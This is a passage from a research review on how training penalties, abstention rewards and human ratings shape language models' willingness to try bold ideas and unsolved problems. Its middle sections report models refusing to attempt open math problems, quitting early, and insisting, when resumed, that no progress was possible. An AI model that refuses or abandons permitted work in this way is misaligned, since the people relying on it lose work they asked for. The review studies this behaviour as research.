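An answer can qualify as an intelligent hallucination without containing anything false, so the measure is really a count of highly rated ideas. The definition of a defective hallucination also mentions a lack of innovation, so a judge might excuse an error in an idea that sounds original. Answers were limited to 70 tokens (words or word pieces), which left little room for a mistake to show. The relaxed prompt also lowered average feasibility in all six models, which these two counts don't capture. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 3.75 to 3.57.

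### Training a model against false statements

Changing a model's prompt or decoding method provides little evidence of how reward training would affect it. No published experiment appears to have trained a model with an error penalty or a reward for abstaining and then measured the originality of its ideas, though two studies come fairly close.

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on a mixture of creative writing, summarization and question answering. A separate model marked any passage that the source material didn't support. A response with no such passages scored 1 point plus a score for the quality of its writing. Any other response lost points in proportion to its share of unsupported text, so one that was a tenth unsupported scored −0.1 whatever the quality of its writing. The share of creative writing in the mixture fell from 95% at the start of training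 to 5% at the end.

Qwen3-4B's share of unsupported answers on a question-answering test fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, while its score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 16.95% to 27.54%. A single training run can therefore reduce unsupported statements and improve creative writing. The higher writing score doesn't show that penalizing unsupported statements helped, since the model was also rewarded for good writing, and Yu and colleagues say that methods with a single reward fail to improve both.

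HARPO is more usefully compared with a model trained on a weighted sum of the same two kinds of reward, so that good writing could partly make up for unsupported text. That model scored higher than HARPO on creative writing but had a higher rate of unsupported statements in summaries. Making the writing reward conditional on accuracy seems to have reduced creative quality somewhat. Both differences come from single training runs. Yu and colleagues also used data from the creative-writing benchmark to train the model that supplied the rewards, so the gain on that benchmark may overstate the improvement elsewhere.

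The other study, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, uses an all-or-nothing reward that depends on whether anything in a response contradicts retrieved web pages. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer, and the reward alone never favors taking a risk. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its original habit of answering. The researchers also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability, so the method has some built-in protection against timidity.

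The rate of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, fell by only 1.4%. When the researchers instead gave partial credit for the share of claims that checked out, the score fell by 22.8% and false claims fell by less. The loss in instruction following therefore depended heavily on how they scored accuracy. They attribute the larger drop to noise in the checking and to the model's ability to gain partial credit by changing its style.

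AlpacaEval doesn't measure originality, but the all-or-nothing reward leaves room for new ideas. The verifier looks for contradictions and doesn't require support, so a claim that no web page mentions can still earn the full reward. HARPO, by contrast, treats unsupported text as an error. That rule is sensible for a summary, but it would penalize a new hypothesis because no source contains it yet.

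### Does learning to abstain spread?

An abstention reward could also reduce creativity indirectly, if a model that learns to decline some questions starts declining others. Some spread is desirable, because a model should also decline unanswerable questions unlike those in its training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse unanswerable questions and explain why they were unanswerable. The model also got better at refusing unanswerable questions on two benchmarks that were not part of its training. Abstention learned by imitation seems to transfer less well. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that it generalizes poorly to other subjects and that later fine-tuning can erode it.

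The spread could also be harmful. In the trivia experiments by Che and colleagues, penalizing a model on questions it couldn't answer made it stop answering questions it could. This happened within one kind of task and one format. It is still unknown whether a model that learns to abstain on trivia would also withhold a hypothesis or a proof, and the prompt for an open-ended task may not suggest abstaining.

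Offering a model "Unknown" as an option can make it withhold answers it could have given. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models chose "Unknown" and repeated those questions without that option. The models then got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they couldn't work out the answer, they could answer about a third of these questions without guessing. Yet when the researchers asked why the models had abstained, at least 94.6% of the explanations were that the question was unanswerable.

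A 66% chance of being right justifies answering when the error penalty λ is 1, but not when it is 3, so some of these abstentions would be correct under a strict rule. The models had no such rule to follow, so their own explanations are poor evidence of whether abstention training has spread too far. A better test is to remove the option to abstain and score the forced answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports this test on short factual questions, where the model's best guesses were about as accurate as before training.

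## Why do models back away from unsolved problems?

Models sometimes decline to attempt unsolved problems, or stop working on them long before they have to, and people who use models for research have learned to write prompts that discourage this. The cause is hard to establish because error penalties in training, a realistic estimate of the chance of success, and a habit of keeping work short could each produce the behavior.

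### A prompt written to prevent retreat

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks of points joined by edges. According to the conjecture, every network has a set of loops that together pass along each edge exactly twice, unless the network contains a bridge, an edge whose removal would break a connected part of the network in two. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces form such a set.

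In *Prompt used for “A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*, OpenAI told the model to assume that a complete proof exists, not to answer that the problem is open, and not to search the web to find out whether it was. OpenAI said it would not accept proofs of special cases, reductions to other unproved conjectures, "best effort" summaries or explanations of why the problem is difficult. It told the model to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up.

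Other instructions were meant to widen the search. The model could run up to 64 agents at once, and OpenAI wanted them to start with substantially different approaches. Most agents weren't supposed to know which approach currently looked best, so that they wouldn't all converge on the same attractive but incomplete idea. If an approach got stuck on a missing step as hard as the conjecture itself, the model could assign more agents to it only after an agent proposed a new mechanism. Some agents were assigned to look for flaws in every candidate proof.

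OpenAI evidently expected the model to call the problem open, hand in a partial result or settle on one approach too soon. The document contains only the prompt that worked, so readers can't tell how much any of the instructions helped. It also doesn't give the length of the run, so they can't tell whether the eight-hour minimum made a difference.

### Refusals and partial answers

*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes outright refusals. AdaBoost is a machine-learning algorithm that combines many weak classification rules. After choosing each rule, it gives more weight to the examples that rule got wrong. In 2012, three researchers asked whether those weights always settle into a repeating cycle, and the question was still open when Wang put it to three models.

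Claude Opus 4.6 often declined to try because it could tell that the question was unsolved, and Wang ran into refusals from all the models as the project went on. GPT-5.4 Pro made the most sophisticated attempts, while Gemini Deep Think often presented solutions with flaws that the other models spotted immediately. Wang's problem statement labeled the question "Unsolved problem target", so the models could tell it was open without recognizing it. Wang did not report trying the same text without the label.

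When a model refused or gave only partial results, Wang praised its progress so far, urged it to keep pushing, and told it that the only goal was a complete and correct resolution. The models continued, but encouragement alone led to no real progress.

Dividing the work between two models was more successful. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted proofs, while Opus 4.6 summarized the attempts in fresh conversations and suggested what to try next. Opus 4.6 had regularly refused to attempt the problem, but it was willing to judge other attempts and was more willing than GPT-5.4 Pro to recommend abandoning a direction. It therefore seems to have been reluctant to produce a solution rather than to discuss the problem.

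GPT-5.4 Pro first wrote that it had no full resolution, but it showed that two small AdaBoost systems could run side by side and compete for updates. If they approached their cycles at suitably mismatched rates, the combined system would never repeat. Opus 4.6 then gave two options: build such a counterexample, or prove that none could exist, which it called unlikely. Wang told GPT-5.4 Pro to pursue the counterexample, and it produced a construction that, after refinement, answered the question by showing that the weights don't always settle into a cycle.

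The original work took about two weeks and more than 130 prompts to GPT-5.4 Pro. A reward only for complete solutions would have scored the crucial partial answer the same as a refusal. OpenAI's instruction to assume that a proof exists would also have been harmful, because the answer to the question was no.

### Stopping with time left

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured how soon agents give up. It gave seven agents 50 mathematical problems. Forty had been open at the start of 2026 but had since been solved, and 10 were still open. Each agent had three hours per problem and had to submit its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Yao and colleagues told the agents about the time limit and removed lines that revealed whether a problem was open, though a model might still recognize a famous problem.

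They ran the test in two ways. In one, the session ended when the agent stopped. In the other, if an agent stopped early without a proof that passed the initial check, the software resumed the same session with a message that gave the remaining time and suggested concrete work to try. Yao and colleagues also compared agents that had no web access with agents that could search the web freely. Here are the results for the 40 solved problems, with the agents that stopped soonest at the top:

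| Agent | Median minutes before stopping, no web | Solved, no web: left alone | Solved, no web: resumed | Solved, web: left alone | Solved, web: resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.7 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.1 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.2 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.3 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90.0 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 13 |
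| Qwen3.8-27B | 180.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The three agents that stopped soonest gained the most from being resumed. Working longer was not enough by itself, since Qwen3.8-27B used nearly all its time without being encouraged to, but solved nothing when it had no web access.

The gains without web access also took a lot of time. When resumed, GPT-6.1 Sol ran for the full three hours on 40 of the 50 problems, so its five extra solutions came from at least 120 hours of work. The model may also have seen some of the solutions in training. Fifteen problems remain after excluding those that OpenAI's models helped solve and those with solutions from before the model's training cutoff. On these, resuming the model raised the number solved from two to four.

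The results with web access are better evidence that the agents gave up too soon. A Lean proof was publicly available for 34 of the 40 problems, and nearly all the successes came from agents that found a published solution. Sonnet 5.5 still stopped after a median of 24 seconds when left alone. Resuming it led to 18 more solutions, so it had been giving up on problems it could solve by finding and adapting an answer.

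Without web access, Sonnet 5.5 often did not start working again when it was resumed. In 41 of its 50 attempts, the software eventually ended the session because the agent kept replying without using any tools. Yao and colleagues report that it mostly repeated that no progress was possible. The two GPT agents usually worked until time ran out.

### Hundreds of results from single prompts

Models can also be very productive on open problems without such repeated urging. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model, each of which solved an open problem or made substantial progress on one. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three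 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The release covered 90 of the top 500 math problems in one AI-generated ranking. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for a single object to refute a conjecture.

These results show that not every model must be coaxed through many rounds before it will work on an open problem. They are weaker evidence of how willing this model was, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, and a single prompt can contain a lot of encouragement, as the one for the cycle double cover conjecture did. OpenAI also gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the published figures don't show how many of the other 3,600 or so it seriously attempted and how many it declined.

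About 9% of the problems produced a result and about 6% a full solution. Leech and colleagues compare this with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The difference is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems and how much computation it used on the failures.

Some famous problems have also been solved. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. A model trained on older writing about such problems could easily underestimate the chance of solving them.

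### Announced successes and the success rate

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because developers seldom disclose which problems their models failed to solve. So they fixed a list of 68 conjectures in advance. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Paul Erdős's problems, chose what seemed the hardest and most interesting ones still open in August 2026.

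Five models each had one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each of the 68 conjectures in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%), and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none. Early quitting is unlikely to explain the four scores of zero, because the software kept each agent working until it found a proof or reached a limit.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, including the original ones, it resolved five conjectures:

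| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of the cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem #1 dates from 1931 and asks how tightly whole numbers can be packed if no two groups of them may have the same sum. An announcement of just the five successes would have sounded spectacular, but it would have left out that the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total and that all 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures had failed.

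GPT-6 Astra's successes were also uneven. It solved two of the problems every time and most of the others never, so its average score of 3% doesn't mean that each problem had a 3% chance of being solved. Problems #548 and #571 show that one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. The 3% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 9%, because the problems, budgets and definitions of success all differed.

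The repeated successes included several distinct arguments. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three among the six disproofs of #74 and three among the four proofs of #126. D'Aliberti and colleagues found less variety when they asked leading models for colorings of a network, although the tasks are very different.

Solving an open problem doesn't always require a new kind of idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. One of the most important results in OpenAI's October release limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which affects how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Counts of solved problems are therefore good evidence of what models can achieve,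 but poor evidence of how often they propose unusual approaches.

### Costly failures, long odds or limited effort

If a model has a 3% chance of solving a problem, declining scores better on average than trying when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.03, so even a small penalty could teach the model to decline. Human raters could also teach it to decline if they prefer an honest "this is an open problem" to a long proof with a mistake in it.

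If penalties are the cause, two copies of a model trained with different penalties should behave differently on the same problem, even when equally able to solve it. Nobody has run that experiment on unsolved problems. Wang and Yao and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary the training. Different training rewards could explain why Wang's three models responded so differently to one question, but the models also differed in ability and in many other ways. Training a model for its best attempt should make it more willing to try, but nobody has tested this on unsolved problems that the model has the option to decline.

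A model might also decline because it correctly judges that it will probably fail. In the FrontierMath Erdős test, four of the five models would have lost nothing by giving up immediately, and each would have saved up to $20,400. If this explanation is right, models should try harder when they believe a solution exists and rarely give up on problems they can solve. The second prediction fails for Sonnet 5.5 with web access, which abandoned many problems it could solve with the tools it had. It may have sincerely expected to fail, but it badly underestimated what it could do.

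Low odds justify stopping only if trying is expensive compared with the value of success. At $300 per attempt, a 3% success rate means about $10,000 per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom think may be a modest price for an important open problem. To judge this well, a model needs to know what a solution is worth to the person asking.

The remaining possibility is that models have learned to finish quickly on every problem. In that case they should also stop early on long tasks with known solutions, and a plain instruction to continue should help. The GPT agents fit this account fairly well, because they usually worked for the full three hours when the software kept resuming them. Sonnet 5.5 without web access fits it less well, because it kept insisting that no progress was possible. A penalty for failed attempts or a pessimistic estimate would explain that response better.

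An accident in the FrontierMath Erdős test suggests that stated budgets affect how models work. The software used the wrong prices for GPT-6 Astra, so when the model had spent $300, its budget display showed only about $160. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the model paced its work by the display and might have behaved differently if it had known the true figure. Telling a model its budget doesn't always keep it working, though. Yao and colleagues told their agents about the three-hour limit, and some still stopped within a minute.

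The successful prompts don't distinguish between these explanations, because they change several things at once. In the cycle double cover prompt, the assurance that a proof exists should make a model more optimistic, the rejection of partial results makes retreating less useful, and the eight-hour minimum requires more effort. OpenFrontiers comes closest to a controlled test, because it compares the same agents on the same problems. But the message used to resume a session also included suggestions for what to do next, so the gains could have come from the extra time, the suggestions or both. Wang says that the AdaBoost project did not compare models or workflows under controlled conditions.

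A better experiment would give one model the same problems and the same amount of computation, with and without the word "unsolved". Some sessions would resume with only an instruction to continue, and others with an assurance that a solution exists. Researchers would repeat this with copies of the model that differ only in the error penalty used in training. They would also need to include long problems with known solutions, to see whether the model stops early on those too.

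So far, there is good evidence that some models give up too soon, but only indirect evidence that error penalties are the cause. Someone who wants a model to keep trying can already tell it to continue when it answers that a problem is open. Telling the model that a proof exists is riskier, because a model that looks only for a proof will miss the answer if the conjecture is false. That was the case for two of the five Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved, and for the idea that AdaBoost always settles into a cycle.

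## Do the people and models that score research ideas reward novelty?

A program can check a finished Lean proof but not most newly proposed research ideas. To train a model on such ideas, developers have to take the reward from people's ratings or from a reward model that imitates those ratings. The trained model then learns the raters' preference for safe or bold ideas, and often exaggerates it.

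### How a preference passes from raters to a model

Suppose 100 scientists compare two hypotheses about the same disease. One extends a known drug effect to a new group of patients, and the other proposes a mechanism nobody has suspected. Seventy prefer the extension.

Developers commonly fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the chance that a rater prefers idea A to idea B is

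1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two ideas. To reproduce the 70–30 split, the reward model has to score the extension about 0.85 higher, which is ln(70/30). That difference doesn't show why the raters chose as they did, or how much the new mechanism would be worth if it turned out to be real.

Suppose a developer trains a model on these rewards with a KL penalty of weight β. The optimal policy multiplies each idea's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the idea's reward, so the ratio of extensions to new mechanisms grows by a factor of (70/30)^(1/β). If the model starts out proposing the two equally often, the optimal policy proposes the new mechanism 30% of the time at β = 1, about 3% at β = 0.25 and about 0.02% at β = 0.1. With no KL penalty, it never proposes the new mechanism.

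This example has no error penalty and no option to abstain. A moderate preference among raters against the bold idea is enough to make the model almost never propose it, because training maximizes reward rather than matching the proportions of the vote.

### What working scientists prefer

The best evidence on raters' preferences comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used a model to extract each preprint's scientific puzzle and background, and filtered out text that revealed the preprint's hypotheses. They then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses from the remaining text.

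Authors received five of the hypotheses for their own paper and rated each on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how favorably they would view adopting it. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The scientists rewarded novelty, but much less than probability. When a scientist rated one idea a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher. A point of feasibility added 0.13 and a point of novelty added 0.12, so an idea needed about 2.6 extra points of novelty to make up for one lost point of probability. If a bold idea scores 8 for novelty and 4 for probability, and an equally feasible safe idea scores 5 and 7, willingness to adopt the safe idea would be 0.57 points higher under these weights.

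Offsetting a one-point drop in probability took about 2.0 points of novelty in social science and 2.7 in biology. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because failed experiments cost more in the life sciences. A developer who hired only biologists as raters would therefore train a somewhat more cautious model than one who hired social scientists.

Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. For each increase of 0.1 in a standard measure of textual similarity, they rated ideas about 0.3 points lower on novelty and 0.3 points higher on probability. Given the weights above, the lower novelty rating reduced willingness to adopt much less than the higher probability rating raised it. Similarity added another 0.13 points of willingness to adopt even after Bao and colleagues accounted for all three ratings.

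Even a scientist who cared only about average results would want ideas that are likely to be true, so the preference that Bao and colleagues call risk aversion may have another explanation. These scientists were judging follow-ups to their own work, and a person can carry out only a few of those. A system that can test hundreds of ideas with little effort should give much less weight to each idea's chance of success. If it learns to judge ideas from people who can test only a few, it will be more cautious than it needs to be.

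### What the models proposed

Bao and colleagues also compared the models' hypotheses with the scientists' own. A null hypothesis states that there is no effect, relationship or difference, for example that a suspected gene has nothing to do with a disease. The scientists proposed few of these, and every one of the 26 models proposed fewer still, including research agents that could search the web. (The paper's abstract puts it more strongly and says that no model proposes them spontaneously, but the results describe them as rare.)

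The proposed explanation is that journals publish few null results, so models see few in pretraining, which doesn't involve rewards. But all 26 models had also been through post-training, and the study didn't include versions without it, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

The shortage of null claims may be getting worse. Among 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share whose abstracts contained no null claim had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply. Bao and colleagues attribute the reversal to language models. The timing is consistent with that, but many other things changed in research after 2022, and a trend across fields can't show which authors used a model.

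Models without step-by-step reasoning gave similar answers to the same puzzle, even when different companies had made them. Reasoning models differed more from one another and covered a wider range of ideas. Studies of the diversity collapse that RLVR can cause compared repeated attempts by one model before and after training, while the two groups of models here differed in many ways besides their training, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. The comparison between reasoning models and humans was inconclusive. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

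Later work still finds a gap between models' ideas and those of human researchers. Chen (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, concludes that strong models produce reasonable ideas, but from a range that is narrower than that of human papers and shifted relative to it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with papers published in 2026 in four areas of computing. The agents fell well short of the human researchers. They were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers went on to pursue.

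A benchmark of this kind can't treat every departure from human choices as a fault, because an idea that no one has published might be useless or ahead of its time. *IdeaTaste* measures the proposals' variety and their agreement with human papers, but variety doesn't show which unmatched ideas are good.

### Training on ratings, citations and rubrics

Bao and colleagues used their ratings to train a reward model based on Qwen3-14B. Given two hypotheses for the same paper, it had to predict which one the scientist had rated higher for novelty, feasibility or probability. Here is how often several judges chose correctly on pairs that they had not seen in training:

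| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating ideas one at a time | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing two ideas directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

For comparison, two reviewers of the same conference submissions agree 61% of the time about which of two papers is better. They judged finished papers rather than short hypotheses, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well a good judge should do.

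A reward model like this could make a trained model bolder, because it gives novelty its own score. If a developer weighted the three scores as the scientists did, the safe idea in the earlier example would outscore the bold one. With equal weights they would tie, and any extra weight on novelty would put the bold one ahead.

Rewarding novelty alone would be risky. When Bao and colleagues trained a reward model only on novelty and tested it on pairs of medical hypotheses, in about 59% of pairs it preferred the hypothesis that scientists had rated less feasible. They used their reward models only to judge ideas, so nobody knows what ideas a model trained on these scores would produce.

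Tong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge on about 700,000 pairs of papers, each pairing a highly cited paper with a less cited one from the same field and period. They then used the judge's scores as the reward to train a second model to propose ideas. Its proposals had higher predicted impact than those of the comparison models.

Citations are plentiful, but they also reflect how many people already work on a topic. *TastyBench* tested whether models could use summaries of papers to predict how quickly those papers would gather citations. The models did badly, and *TastyBench* also suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure of taste. A reward based on early citations would favor topics that are already popular over ideas that take years to catch on.

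*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a model to extract research goals from published papers, along with criteria for judging a plan to reach each goal. Qwen3-30B was trained to write plans that met these criteria. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the machine-learning goals they considered. The criteria can catch a vague or impractical plan, but each goal's criteria come from a paper that took one particular approach, so a plan that takes a very different approach may fail to meet some of them.

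### Ratings before and after the work

A proposal can also sound more novel than it turns out to be. In an earlier experiment, researchers in natural language processing rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether that lead would last in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from a human expert or from the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

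Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. This closed the gap between the two groups, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

A reward model trained on ratings of proposals would have rewarded the ideas that later lost their lead. Collecting ratings after the work is done would fix this, but each idea takes more than 100 hours to carry out, so few developers could collect enough ratings to train a model. The model's ideas may still have been worth trying, because each project was a single attempt at one idea, and a risky idea can be worth pursuing even if one attempt will usually fail.

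### Can automated judges do better?

Bao and colleagues also had three models rate the ideas, using the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. None of the correlations between the models' ratings and the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35. The models gave most ideas similar scores, a little above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores hardly helped.

Asking a model to compare two ideas directly worked much better than asking for ratings. For o4-mini Deep Research, it raised accuracy on novelty from 43% to 61%, which means that the rating format caused much of the error. But the models' choices could change when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning. During training, a judge this sensitive to wording could reward an idea for reasons unrelated to its quality.

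Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested newer models on proposals for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals answering 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

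Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a rater's preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that raters still held with strong confidence afterward. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals that a confident rater scored at least two points apart. They estimate that experienced researchers would choose the same proposal as that rater 77% of the time.

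The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the rater's choice 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so most models were indistinguishable from guessing. Those included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

The models often erred by focusing on how well a proposal answered the original question, although the researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Baig and colleagues also report that reversing the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to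 25 points.

Systematic errors in judging are worse for training than random ones. If a judge were right 60% of the time and its errors were independent, the majority verdict of 101 judgments would be right about 98% of the time. But if the judge always favored the proposal closest to the question, repeating the judgment would not correct the bias. The judge would give a low score to an unexpected proposal that reframed the problem, however good it was, and a model trained on those scores would learn to stay close to the question.

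In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that neither the human raters nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The human raters spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little before deciding and could not search the web. Fable 5 did better with more thinking, rising from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, so the results may understate what a careful automated judge could do. *TASTE* also doesn't score novelty separately, so it can't show whether the models or the researchers undervalued original proposals.

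### Choosing experiments with measurable results

Models look much better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code in every run. Each run was limited to 40 hours on one GPU.

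The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. They then measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best expert score on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average a result that took the expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much.

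The contrast with TASTE may come partly from the models, since Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5. The tasks also differ. A model in TASTE makes one prediction about a proposal that nobody carries out, whereas a model in TasteVal sees the result of each experiment before it chooses the next. TASTE also counts any disagreement with the human rater as an error, even if the model's choice would have led to better research, while a model in TasteVal that disagrees with the experts wins if its experiments work.

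TasteVal also makes bold choices less risky. The final score depends on one submission that the model selects, so a failed experiment wastes only the computing time it used. If a model ran 20 two-hour experiments, each with an independent 10% chance of a large improvement, it would have an 88% chance of at least one success. A human rater might reasonably have rejected any one of those experiments as unlikely to work. Systems that search for solutions using scores computed by a program have the same advantage.

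Anthropic found a similar strength in its study of AI agents that look for ways to reduce misbehavior in other models. On a benchmark of deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers, and it remained effective on a model 4.5 times as large. Here too, the agents could measure whether an idea worked.

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they designed their tasks for quick feedback and easy verification. They also supplied the problems, so TasteVal doesn't measure whether a model can pick interesting ones, even though their definition of research taste includes that skill. A model could be excellent at choosing experiments and still never propose an original question.

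Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic propose studies of American politics, each pairing a question with a research design. Without knowing who had written what, doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

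The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they usually preferred the designs of models released in 2026. They still usually rated Snyder's questions as more important than the newer models' questions. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so better feedback during the task can't explain why the newer models did better on design than on importance. Researchers may share clearer standards for a good design, such as whether it can separate cause from coincidence, than for an important question.

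The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore wonder whether the quality of a question in their field is a real standard that models have yet to meet, or depends partly on who asked it. Either way, such judgments would be difficult to train on. When many raters' tastes conflict, a reward model averages out most of the differences and keeps the preferences they share. If those raters resemble the scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed, they will share a preference for ideas that are likely to be true.

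## What do bold answers cost when they are wrong?

A failed proposal takes up at least the time needed to find out that it fails. Suppose a model offers 20 independent ideas, each with a 5% chance of working. On average, one will work, and the chance that at least one works is 64%. Testing the whole list takes 20 minutes if a program can test each idea in a minute, but 20 weeks if each idea needs a week of an expert's time.

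### How the cost of checking changes the threshold

Let V be the value of a success and c the time a check takes, both measured in weeks of expert work. An idea with chance p of working is worth checking when p > c/V. If a success is worth 10 weeks, the threshold is 10% for the week-long check and about 0.004% for the one-minute check. A model that withholds every idea with less than a 5% chance of working is much too cautious for someone who can use the one-minute check and too bold for someone who needs the week-long one.

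A check can also let a wrong idea through. Suppose it misses a fraction m of the wrong ones, and each idea that gets through does harm H, for example because other people build on it. Checking an idea then gains, on average,

pV − c − (1 − p)mH,

which is positive when

p > (c + mH)/(V + mH).

If checks use no resources, this threshold is the earlier one for a novel success, λ/(V + λ), with mH replacing the error penalty λ. The right penalty therefore depends on how often errors go undetected and how much harm they do.

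Here are the results for the 20 ideas if an accepted error costs 50 weeks of work:

| Check | Average net gain, no errors missed | Threshold | Average net gain, 2% of errors missed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | +10 weeks | 0.004% | −9 weeks | 9% |
| One expert week | −10 weeks | 10% | −29 weeks | 18% |

The fast check does more harm than good if it misses even one error in 50. The list contains 19 wrong ideas on average, so 0.38 wrong ideas get through, along with one good idea. More than a quarter of the accepted ideas are then wrong. If each idea had a 50% chance of working, the same check would leave only about 2% of the accepted ideas wrong. Ideas that are unlikely to work therefore need a stricter check than safe ideas do.

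Calibrated confidence reports would reduce the time spent on checking. If the model accurately reported that four of the ideas had a 20% chance and the other 16 had a 1.25% chance, the expert could check only the first four. Assuming the check misses nothing, this would take 4 weeks and return 8 on average, instead of taking 20 and returning 10.

### Ten proofs that needed experts

First Proof is a set of ten research-level math problems that tests whether AI systems can write correct, checkable proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how an internal model attempted all ten. The company published the attempts on February 14, 2026. Six days later, after feedback from experts, it believed at least five had a high chance of being correct, and several others were still under review.

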